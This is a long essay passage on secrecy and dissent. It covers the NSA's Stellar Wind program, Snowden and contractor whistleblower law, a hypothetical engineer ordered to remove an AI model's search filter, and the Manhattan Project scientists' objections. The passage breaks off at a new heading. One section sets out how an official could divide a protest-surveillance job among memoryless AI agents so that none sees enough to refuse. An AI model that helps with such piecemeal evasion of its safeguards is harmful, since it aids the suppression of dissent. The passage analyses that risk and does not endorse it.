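None of these people was asked to do anything that revolts the heart, as Judge Halevi put it in the Kafr Qasim case. Whether the chaining was illegal depended on where the records came from and how FISA applied to them, and Philbin and Goldsmith took months to work out how FISA applied, even with the opinions in front of them. So the orders these people received were not manifestly unlawful. The field agent wasn't on the list of 3,033, and considerably more people than that must have done some work for Stellar Wind without knowing it.

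Some of the NSA's staff had reason to wonder whether the program was legal. In December 1999 the Justice Department had told the agency that it could not trace contacts through telephone numbers presumed to belong to Americans, even if the numbers were hidden from its analysts, because doing so would count as electronic surveillance under FISA. Less than two years later the NSA was collecting Americans' records on a much larger scale. But on 8 October 2001 Hayden briefed the first analysts, programmers and mathematicians. He told them that the president had authorized the program, that the general counsel had found it legal, and that they would collect "not one electron or photon more" than the authorization allowed. An analyst who still had doubts could not look up the legal opinion or ask an outside lawyer. The statute that protects civil servants who refuse illegal orders does not cover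 the NSA, the CIA or the FBI.

Those who objected usually knew something from outside their own compartment. Baker did not yet have access to the program when an FBI colleague told him that "something spooky" was going on. He then found a strange passage in an application to the surveillance court, which the FBI would not explain, and he had read enough applications to know that it didn't belong. After he gained access, he refused to handle an application that contained information from the program. The White House had resisted telling the court, but it then let Hayden brief the presiding judge, who required the government to keep such information out of applications unless the court knew about it. Hayden also declined to use part of his authority. When Addington pointed out that the first authorization could cover calls entirely within the United States, Hayden said the NSA would not collect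 them, and Addington changed the next version.

The companies that carried the calls had their own lawyers, and the NSA told them that taking part was voluntary. The inspector general identifies the companies by letter rather than name. Companies E and F declined, F because it feared legal liability. Their refusals had little effect on the telephone surveillance, because Companies A, B and C carried about 81% of international calls into and out of the country. Company C asked for a written opinion from the attorney general and got a letter that declared the request lawful and directed it to comply. When Gonzales replaced the attorney general as certifier in March 2004, the NSA's letters to the companies disclosed the change. A careful lawyer might have asked why, but A and B went on supplying calls and emails until 2007.

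### What the secrecy protected

Compartments limit the damage that one spy can do. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whose job gave him access to the agency's Soviet sources, betrayed nearly all of them to Moscow in 1985, and at least ten were executed. More sources would probably have survived if each officer had known of only two or three. Compartments also reduce accidental leaks and make it easier to find the source of a deliberate one. Surveillance programs have a further reason for secrecy, because targets who learn which communications the government can intercept might stop using them. Some officials apparently feared in 2001 that even a public debate about amending FISA would reveal too much, though the inspector general had only anecdotal evidence for this.

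These are good reasons for keeping al-Qaeda from learning which companies helped the NSA, but much weaker reasons for keeping the legal opinion from Deitz. He already knew what the NSA was collecting and how, so even if he had been a spy, showing him Yoo's views on the separation of powers would have added little risk. The NSA's deputy general counsel understood that the White House withheld the opinion as confidential legal advice to the president. Confidentiality protects candid advice, but the president was also asking an agency to act on this advice. Letting Deitz, Brenner, Bybee and Thompson read the opinion would have added at most Bybee and Thompson to a list that had passed 500 people by June 2002.

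Publishing such opinions carries greater risks. If the government announces that it may wiretap without a warrant in wartime, its enemies can guess that it is doing so, even if a censor removes every technical detail. Lawyers who expect publication may also write less frankly or give their advice orally, which would leave less for a later reviewer like Philbin to find. But terrorists already had to assume that the NSA was listening, while Congress and the public did not know that the president claimed a power to override FISA. Publishing the legal conclusion after a delay, with the operational facts removed, seems a reasonable compromise.

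A legal opinion can be flawed even when more lawyers see it. Yoo also worked on the legality of harsh interrogation, another highly secret program. At least three lawyers in his office, including Bybee and Philbin, helped or supervised him, and he consulted others outside the office. Goldsmith still had to withdraw the main opinion in 2004. Wider access gives people a chance to notice a mistake, but lawyers who want the same answer may still miss it.

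### Dividing the work among AI agents

AI agents could divide a secret task much further than the NSA did. This argument is an inference, not an experimental result. Stellar Wind needed hundreds of people in its first year because analysts had to sleep, go on leave and read documents at human speed. Managers could not split the work finely because each person needed enough context to do the job. Colleagues who share an office also talk to each other, and Baker began asking questions because of a colleague's remark.

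Suppose an official wants a list of the people who organize protests against the government. One AI agent transcribes recordings of meetings for an archive. A second picks out the speakers' names, a third matches the names to telephone numbers, and a fourth ranks the numbers by how many others they contact. A fifth fills in a form for each of the top thousand. The official can start every agent with an empty memory, give it only its own piece, and tell it that a lawyer has approved the work. None of them would hear a remark from a colleague or remember a similar job from last month. An agent trained to refuse to help suppress dissent might still do its part, because all it sees is a transcription or arithmetic task.

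Some agent or person still has to divide the job and combine the results. If the official asks one AI agent to manage the others, that agent will probably learn enough to object. He can avoid this by writing the plan himself and using ordinary software to pass the files along, though that takes skill and some tasks are hard to divide. An agent that ranks telephone numbers without knowing why will make mistakes that an informed analyst would have caught, such as ranking a pizzeria first.

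Investigators could also reconstruct such a program more easily than they did Stellar Wind. Ashcroft, Yoo and Card declined to be interviewed about Stellar Wind, and Addington's office did not reply to an interview request. Computers can keep every instruction each agent received, so one person with all the records could see the whole program. But the official who divides the work may also control the records, and can decide who, if anyone, is told about the program.

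## Edward Snowden and the law that protects cleared contractors

### What Snowden could report in 2013

Edward Snowden, who disclosed the draft history of Stellar Wind, worked on NSA systems as a cleared contractor, an employee of a private company who holds a security clearance and does classified work for the state. He was never an NSA employee. After leaving the CIA in 2009, he worked first for Dell and then, for less than three months in 2013, for Booz Allen Hamilton. In May 2013 he flew from Hawaii to Hong Kong and gave journalists a large collection of NSA files. The first article, on 5 June, revealed a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' calling records every day.

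Snowden knew much more than an analyst who worked on one step of a program, because as a systems administrator he had maintained and moved other people's files and could read documents from many programs. According to his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), he found the Stellar Wind history because someone had left a copy on a system where it did not belong. But he could achieve little by refusing to work. Booz Allen would have replaced him and the NSA would have gone on collecting the records, so he had to tell someone if he wanted to change anything.

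Snowden could have gone to his supervisors, the NSA's lawyers or an inspector general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019), the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also let an employee or contractor with an "urgent concern" report it to Congress through an inspector general. Despite its name, the act only sets out a procedure and does not forbid retaliation. A presidential directive of October 2012, PPD-19, did forbid intelligence agencies to fire or demote their own employees for reporting wrongdoing, but that ban did not cover contractors' staff.

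Robert Litt, the intelligence community's top lawyer, later explained the difficulty by saying that a contractor "isn't working for the government", so whether to fire someone is "up to the contractor" (The Intercept, 2015). According to the article, Hillary Clinton and other public figures were wrong to say that the proper channels would have protected Snowden from reprisal.

Snowden may have had one weak argument that the statute on defense contractors protected him. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so Booz Allen was a defense contractor. The president signed a law in January 2013 that added an exception for intelligence work to the statute, but the exception did not take effect until July, so the older version seems still to have applied in May. However, that version protected a report of lawbreaking only if the violation was related to a contract, and the mass collection of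 telephone records is hard to describe that way.

### What he says he reported

Snowden told the *Washington Post* in December 2013 that he had raised his concerns with four superiors, starting in October 2012. He said he showed them and 15 colleagues a map of how much data the NSA collected in each country and asked what the public would think of it. In written testimony to the European Parliament in March 2014, he said he had told more than ten officials, none of whom acted.

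The NSA replied that it had interviewed his supervisors and co-workers and found no evidence for this. In May 2014 it released the one relevant email it had found. Snowden had written to the agency's lawyers on 5 April 2013 about a training course that listed federal statutes and executive orders together, asking which took precedence. A lawyer answered that an executive order cannot override a statute. The NSA said Snowden had asked a legal question and raised no concern about wrongdoing. The question looks more pointed if he had already read about Stellar Wind, in which a president's authorization did override a statute. But his email mentioned no program, so the lawyer had no reason to read it as a complaint.

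The House Intelligence Committee, in a 2016 report on Snowden, also found no evidence that he had taken his concerns to any oversight official. It called him a "serial exaggerator and fabricator" and said that most of the files he took had nothing to do with privacy. The committee was not a neutral judge, because it was responsible for overseeing the programs he exposed. Spoken complaints leave few records, and colleagues who heard them had good reason to keep quiet. Still, nobody has produced a formal complaint from Snowden to an inspector general or to Congress, and he probably never filed one.

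The committee added that Snowden could have come to it under the 1998 law. That was true, but he would have had no protection from reprisal, and the committee already knew about the telephone program. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate's intelligence committee, had warned since 2011 that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining it. A confidential report is much less useful when the overseers already know about a program and most of them approve of it.

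Publication had a larger effect. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act did not authorize the bulk collection of calling records, and Congress ended the program the same year. Prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft of government property and two offenses under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since. In 2013 American whistleblower law did not protect people who gave classified files to journalists, and it still doesn't.

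### Which law covers whom

Congress has since enacted much of the protection that Snowden lacked. Employers may not punish an employee for a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing about a listed subject to a listed recipient. The lists differ by statute, as does the employee's chance of reaching a court.

Most employees of federal contractors come under one of two nearly identical statutes. 10 U.S.C. 4701 applies to companies that work for the Defense Department or NASA. 41 U.S.C. 4712, which began as a pilot program in 2013, covers most civilian agencies. Both protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a violation of law related to a federal contract or grant. They also cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

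An engineer who loses her job over such a report has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to decide and can order the company to rehire her with back pay. If the agency head refuses, or does nothing within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. She has to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Dupont (2026), in *DOD Contractor Owes $1.2M In Whistleblower Suit, Jury Says*, reports that a former employee of a defense contractor in Colorado was awarded $1.2 million in such a suit.

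But neither statute would help someone in Snowden's position today. They do not apply to intelligence agencies, or to a contractor employee's disclosure about an intelligence agency's activity. They also exclude anything the employee discovered while working for such an agency, even if it concerned something else.

Congress wrote a separate law for those employees, 50 U.S.C. 3234, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. It has protected employees of the NSA, the CIA and several other agencies since 2014, and their contractors' employees since January 2018. Unlike section 4701, it covers reports of a violation of any federal law, whether or not a contract is involved. But it protects reports to fewer recipients. An NSA contractor's employee may go to the intelligence committees or one of their members, but the list does not include the rest of Congress, the Government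 Accountability Office or a court.

The greatest difference is that section 3234 leaves enforcement to the president and offers no route to a court. Someone whose agency rejects a complaint can ask for a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. The statute also does not cover dismissals under certain special powers, such as those an agency finds to be in the interest of the United States, provided that the agency notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days.

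Secrecy doesn't seem enough to justify denying an NSA contractor any outside hearing. The FBI has many secrets too, and since December 2022 its employees have been able to take reprisal complaints to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which is outside the FBI. There are still reasons to keep these disputes out of court. A trial over a dismissal at the NSA might require evidence about the program that the employee complained of, and an untrustworthy employee could file a complaint mainly to become harder to remove.

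Service members have their own law, 10 U.S.C. 1034, which also applies to those assigned to intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018). A sergeant and a Booz Allen engineer at adjacent desks at the NSA may therefore have different rights when they report the same thing.

| Law | Who is covered | Who may receive the report | Remedy | Court |
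|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors, except on intelligence work | Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, contract overseers, law enforcement, courts and grand juries, the company's own investigators | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs | Federal district court, with a jury if either side asks |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of civilian agencies' contractors, with the same exception | Similar to section 4701 | Similar to section 4701 | Federal district court |
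| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Employees and contractors' employees of the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies, but not the FBI | The Director of National Intelligence, inspectors general, supervisors and agency heads, congressional intelligence committees and their members | Set by the president's procedures | None in the statute |
| 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Employees and contractors' employees who lose a clearance or access to secrets | The Director of National Intelligence, supervisors and agency heads, inspectors general, Congress through the 1998 procedure | Appeal within the agency, which can restore the clearance | No suit over the merits of the decision |
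| 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Members of the armed forces | Members of Congress, inspectors general, the chain of command, military investigators | Investigation and correction of the military record | At most, limited review of the records board's decision |

### Losing a clearance

An agency can put a contractor's employee out of work without asking the company to fire her. If it withdraws her clearance, the company cannot let her do classified work and may have no other work to give her.

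Section 3341(j) bars agencies from revoking a clearance in reprisal for a protected disclosure, and Congress extended it to contractors' employees in 2018. PPD-19 contains a similar ban for federal employees, and *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide for federal staff, directs them to their own agency's inspector general. In both cases the government makes the first decision, and courts are very unlikely to review it because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

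Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose some convictions and his past drinking, then removed him from his job, which required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could review whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether Egan deserved the clearance.

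The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting whether a person might someday betray secrets, which an outside board has no good way to check. It thought officials should err on the side of denial, since one wrong approval can do great harm. This reasoning makes sense for deciding who may work on submarines, but much less for deciding whether an official revoked a clearance out of revenge, because that question is about past conduct, which courts judge every day. Lower courts have still generally applied *Egan* to claims of discrimination and retaliation, because they can rarely judge an official's motive without judging the official's reasons for the decision.

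The Court left Congress free to provide otherwise, but section 3341(j) creates no right to sue over the merits of a clearance decision.

William Greene earned $18,000 a year managing an engineering company that worked for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy revoked his clearance, largely over alleged Communist associations, on the basis of statements from people he could not question. He lost his job and found work as an architectural draftsman at $4,400 a year. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. President Eisenhower then ordered hearings for contractors' employees, and those who lose an ordinary clearance can still usually get a hearing before an administrative judge in the Defense Department. Access to the most sensitive compartments generally falls under separate agency procedures. An employee may be out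 of work for months during either process.

### Reporting a wrong and refusing to commit one

After Timothy Rainey lost his case, Congress widened the right to refuse in 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), but that right covers only civil servants outside the intelligence agencies. None of the contractor statutes has a similar clause, so they don't protect a contractor's employee who silently refuses an illegal order.

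She can improve her position by explaining why she is refusing. If she tells a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct that the order is illegal, her explanation may be a protected disclosure under section 4701. If she works for an intelligence contractor, telling her direct supervisor may be enough. But the company can argue that it dismissed her for not doing the work and would have done so even if she had said nothing. That argument could well succeed, because the law doesn't protect the refusal itself.

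Congress came close to changing this in 2026. The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* would bar companies from punishing people for refusing an order that would require them to violate a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant. The House passed the bill in July, after the Senate had passed its own legislation. The summary on Congress Docket describes an April version that would also extend the protections to the intelligence community. The House bill leaves out intelligence contractors, and the two chambers had to settle their differences before it could go to the president, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. They had apparently not done so by late November, when the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* still included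 no right to refuse in its description of the statutes.

The House bill would also protect refusing less than reporting. An employee who reports needs only a reasonable belief that the information is evidence of wrongdoing. The refusal clause, like the one for civil servants, has no such wording. An engineer who reasonably but mistakenly thought an order illegal would be protected if she reported it but could lose her job if she refused it. Congress may want this difference, because a mistaken report takes up some of an investigator's time, while a mistaken refusal stops lawful work. But an engineer who refused would have to be right about the law in circumstances where Philbin and Goldsmith needed months to work it out.

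At present a company may not retaliate at an official's request, unless the request is a mandatory order within the official's authority. The House bill would also close this loophole by declaring that no executive official has authority to request a reprisal, and would let the agency head propose discipline for an official who requests one.

The bill's definition of a "protected individual" includes contractors and subcontractors as well as their employees. A small AI company that supplied a model to a larger contractor might therefore be able to complain if it lost the work for refusing an illegal order. It is less clear what a company could do if the government took the work away, because the statute's remedies are against contractors and grantees.

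### An engineer told to remove a safeguard

*May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that the Defense Department announced agreements that month with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, to run their AI systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Suppose an engineer at an AI company maintains a model on such a network. The company has built a filter that rejects any request to search Americans' private messages unless the analyst enters a court order number. The customer complains that the filter slows its analysts, and the engineer's manager tells her to remove it.

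The engineer thinks the order is illegal, but that is far from certain, because the law restricts the searches and she will not be making any. The agency may check for court orders elsewhere, in which case the filter only duplicates that check, or the analysts may want to skip the orders altogether. She cannot tell which, because the agency has not told her what the searches are for. Even if the House bill became law, its refusal clause might not cover her, since removing a filter would not necessarily require her to break any rule.

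Her case becomes much stronger if the contract requires the filter and the company intends to tell the government that it is still running. The company could then be seeking payment based on a false statement. The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, has its own ban on retaliation against employees who lawfully try to stop a fraud, and it has no general exception for intelligence contractors. But this helps only if someone deceives the government, and the officials in charge of the contract would already know the filter was gone if they had asked for its removal.

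If she reports the order, her rights depend on who the customer is. On an ordinary Defense Department contract, section 4701 covers her and she may eventually get a jury trial. If the customer is the NSA, she has to rely on section 3234 and the president's procedures. She may not be able to tell which law applies. Lau and Frame report that the NSA and Cyber Command, a military command that is not an intelligence agency, set up a joint task force to bring advanced AI models into Pentagon operations. An engineer on a project like that might need a lawyer to work out whose activity the filter concerns, and the lawyer would need a clearance to hear the details.

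The safest recipients for her are probably an inspector general or a member of an intelligence committee, since both lists include them. She must still send classified details through a secure channel to people entitled to receive them. If a committee then asks the company about the filter, the company must notify the White House immediately under Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026. It must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. The National Law Review explains that the order does not mention employees and cannot cancel their statutory rights. No court has decided whether an instruction under the executive order could count as the kind of mandatory order that excuses a company's reprisal. Representative Jamie Raskin called the executive order "blatantly unlawful", according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Executive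 Order Sets Requirements For Federal Contractors Responding To Congress* (2026).

If the agency suspends her clearance, *Egan* will probably prevent a court from reviewing the merits of that decision. She is still better placed than Greene was, because an AI company usually has plenty of unclassified work and its competitors hire engineers without clearances. But her refusal might barely delay the filter's removal, since a filter outside the model may be a few lines of code that another engineer or a coding agent could delete the same afternoon. Removing a restriction trained into the model itself would take more work and probably more people, some of whom might also object. Her report could matter more than her refusal, because an inspector general can ask why the customer wanted the filter removed.

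### New laws for AI workers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report weaknesses that might let foreign entities steal AI technology, violations of federal law in developing or using AI, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. Sophie Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a whistleblower would need only to act in good faith, without proving that anyone had broken the law. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

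The engineer could use such a law if the filter's removal led to illegal searches. But the bill's central clause, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, protects "any lawful act" of providing information to regulators, law enforcement or Congress. It would not cover sending classified details to an uncleared regulator, which would be unlawful, or refusing to remove the filter, which would not provide information. The bill would help her most with reports that reveal no secrets, such as reporting that the company removed safeguards it had publicly promised to keep.

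California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, would do even less for her. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Illegal searches of messages would not normally qualify, and the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The state attorney general also generally has no right to receive classified information. This protection may not last. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a pending federal bill would move frontier AI safety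 rules from the states to the federal government.

An older California statute, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, may be more useful. It forbids employers to retaliate against workers who refuse to take part in activity that would violate state or federal law. It applies to private companies generally, so an engineer in San Francisco might have a right to refuse that the federal contractor statutes don't give her. Some other states also let workers sue over such retaliation. In 1992 Colorado's highest court let Paul Lorenz sue Martin Marietta, a NASA contractor, for allegedly firing him because he refused to mislead the agency about the quality of the company's materials.

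Unlike Lorenz, whose case did not depend on state secrets, the engineer might need classified instructions from the customer to prove that removing the filter would have violated the law. The federal government can ask a court to exclude such evidence as a state secret, and judges sometimes dismiss a case that cannot proceed without it. If the company says that it let her go because she had lost her clearance, *Egan* may prevent her from challenging that reason too.

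## Scientists who dissented inside secret weapons programs

The scientists who objected to the American atomic bomb in 1945 thought their government was about to make a grave mistake. They did not claim that anyone had broken a rule, which is the kind of report whistleblower laws mostly protect. Building the bomb was lawful, and no court would have called an order to purify plutonium manifestly unlawful. The scientists also had to argue in secret, because telling outsiders about the project was a crime. Dissenters in the Soviet biological and chemical weapons programs had a further objection, that their government was deceiving the world by claiming to have given up these weapons.

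A dissenting scientist may want to stop the work, to change how the government uses the finished weapon, or to change later policy. These aims should be judged separately, because a scientist who fails to stop a bomb may still influence who controls the next one.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in early 1944. He was part of the British team under James Chadwick and had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalled a dinner at the Chadwicks' that March. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, but he stayed another eight or nine months. Late in the year, an American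 intelligence team found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project, and Chadwick passed on the news. Rotblat told a correspondent of The New York Review of Books that this made him decide to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief conceded the file was worthless. But the chief forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. A box with all his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York. According to the Nuclear Museum, the accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964.

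Historians have since complicated Rotblat's account of his departure. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the project pushed him out. Groves was quarreling with the British over French scientists who wanted to visit their old boss, a known Communist, and it suited Chadwick to remove all non-British members of his team. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown adds that Rotblat continued for some years to teach nuclear physics to people who he knew would work on Britain's own atomic program. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that his papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. None of this shows that he lacked a moral reason to leave, and he probably had more than one reason. But if Brown is right, his departure hindered the project even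 less than it seems, because the people he left were glad to see him go.

Los Alamos carried on without Rotblat. He kept his promise of silence, and Wellerstein notes that the story became public only with the 1985 essay. Rotblat had much more influence as a campaigner. He helped organize the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons through the Cold War, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

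### The Franck Report

The next dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first reactor and worked out how to produce plutonium. By 1945 the urgent work had moved elsewhere, and the project needed the Chicago scientists less. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that this shift also gave them time and distance for second thoughts.

On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, briefed its scientists the next day. Seven of them, led by the chemistry director James Franck, wrote a reply within ten days. The others were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard.

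*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted a nuclear arms race. It argued that the United States could not stay safe by keeping its discoveries secret, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science, or by buying up uranium, because Russia surely had some. Other countries, it said, might catch up in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.) Only an international agreement could prevent the race, and other countries would hardly trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and then dropped it without warning. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

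They also considered what to do if no agreement was possible. In that case the race would start when the world learned that the bomb worked, so the United States should delay that day and build up its lead. Their argument against an early attack therefore held whether or not an agreement was possible. But they accepted that the United States might attack Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) blames Compton for the later myth that they opposed any attack.

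Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power*, write that Stimson responded by consulting the Scientific Panel (Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer). But the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) leaves it uncertain whether Stimson saw the report himself, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) says it is unclear how much the administration discussed it. On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier decision.

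Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that Franck's group wanted a demonstration to win other countries' trust before arms control negotiations, but the panel instead considered whether one would make Japan surrender. In the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the four men said they had no special competence in political, social and military problems, although their advice was almost entirely about such problems.

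A demonstration explosion over Tokyo Bay at night would have faded within seconds and left nothing to inspect. Von Hippel and Yoshida think that flattening a forest in the mountains near Tokyo might possibly have done as much to end the war as destroying two distant cities. They are less hopeful about the effect a demonstration would have had on the arms race, given how suspicious Stalin was. So even if Franck's group had changed how the government used the bomb, they might not have achieved what they wanted.

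### A petition and a poll

Leo Szilard helped start the Manhattan Project by drafting the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in 1939. By July 1945 he no longer expected to prevent the bombing of Japanese cities, but he wanted scientists to go on record as opposing it on moral grounds. In a letter to colleagues at other sites, Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter*, wrote that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes. He thought scientists on the project would have less excuse than those Germans for staying silent.

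Szilard softened the first draft of his petition because some colleagues disliked the wording. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the government had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people in Chicago signed, including the physicist Eugene Wigner and many junior chemists and research assistants. Only two of the seven members of the Franck Report committee, Szilard and Nickson, signed the petition.

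Wigner took a copy to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced the uranium for the bomb. In his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, counted 67 names on a version there that called for a demonstration and another 18 on a petition of 13 July. His total of about 152 includes 67 names from Chicago, rather than 70. The army stopped the collection of signatures at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition, so the people assembling the bombs had no chance to sign.

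Compton meanwhile asked Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave them five options:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
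| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep everything as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the ballot to Thursday, 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), an antiquarian bookseller, places the poll before the bomb test of 16 July, which would fit Thursday, 12 July. About 250 people could have voted, and 150 did. Daniels had told the section chiefs to show the questions to "some of the members" of their groups, so the voters were not a random sample.

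People have drawn opposite conclusions from these numbers. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, added the 15% to the 46% and concluded that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report*, in 1960, added the 46% to the 26% and found that 72% wanted a demonstration first. Both totals include the 69 voters who chose "a military demonstration in Japan," but nobody knows what they took that phrase to mean. Some may have imagined a naval base and others an empty valley. A safer conclusion is that 127 of the 150 did not choose the option closest to what the government did about three weeks later. Only 19 would have kept the bomb out of the war.

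### How the petition reached a filing cabinet

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. On 19 July he gave Compton the petition in a sealed envelope, to be opened only by someone authorized to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July along with the poll and a letter claiming that the papers generally supported the existing plans. The same day, the army ordered its bombers to drop the first bomb as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. Groves's office delivered the package to Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe, and Stimson's assistant George Harrison put it in a secret file.

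A War Department memorandum of May 1946, which Gest reproduces, gives the reasons: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been free to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country. All three sound like ordinary office procedure. Groves and his staff could avoid arguing with 70 scientists by passing the envelope along slowly.

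Gest regrets that Truman never saw the petition, but he agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for anyone to reverse. The petition probably wouldn't have changed the plan even if Truman had read it, since even Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, could not. Bard sat on the Interim Committee, dissented from its advice to use the bomb without warning, and resigned on 1 July. According to one historian, he then met Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary, and Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully.

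The signers ran some risk. Two later lists in the archives class them as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published details of the lists with the text of Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists do not show that anyone lost a job for signing. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified as secret. An officer explained to Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

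### Civilian control

The scientists had more success once the bomb was no longer a secret. In the fall of 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency. Szilard and others went to Washington to oppose it, formed organizations and asked for longer hearings. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the public generally supported them, partly because politically active scientists were a novelty. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the Franck Report in May 1946. That August Truman signed an act that put atomic energy under five civilian commissioners.

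The scientists' lobbying for civilian control is the best American example of dissenting weapons scientists changing later policy, but it is hard to say how much of the change they caused. Truman and several senators favored civilian control for their own reasons. The lobbyists also included many people who had raised no objection in July 1945. The public listened to them largely because they had built the bomb, and if they had all left with Rotblat, they would have been obscure physicists who had quit during a war.

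The scientists also got less than they wanted. The act kept strict secrecy and even allowed the death penalty for some disclosures, and the civilian commission later built thousands of bombs. International control, the main aim of the Franck Report, failed when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections and on who would give up what first.

### Two defectors from a forbidden program

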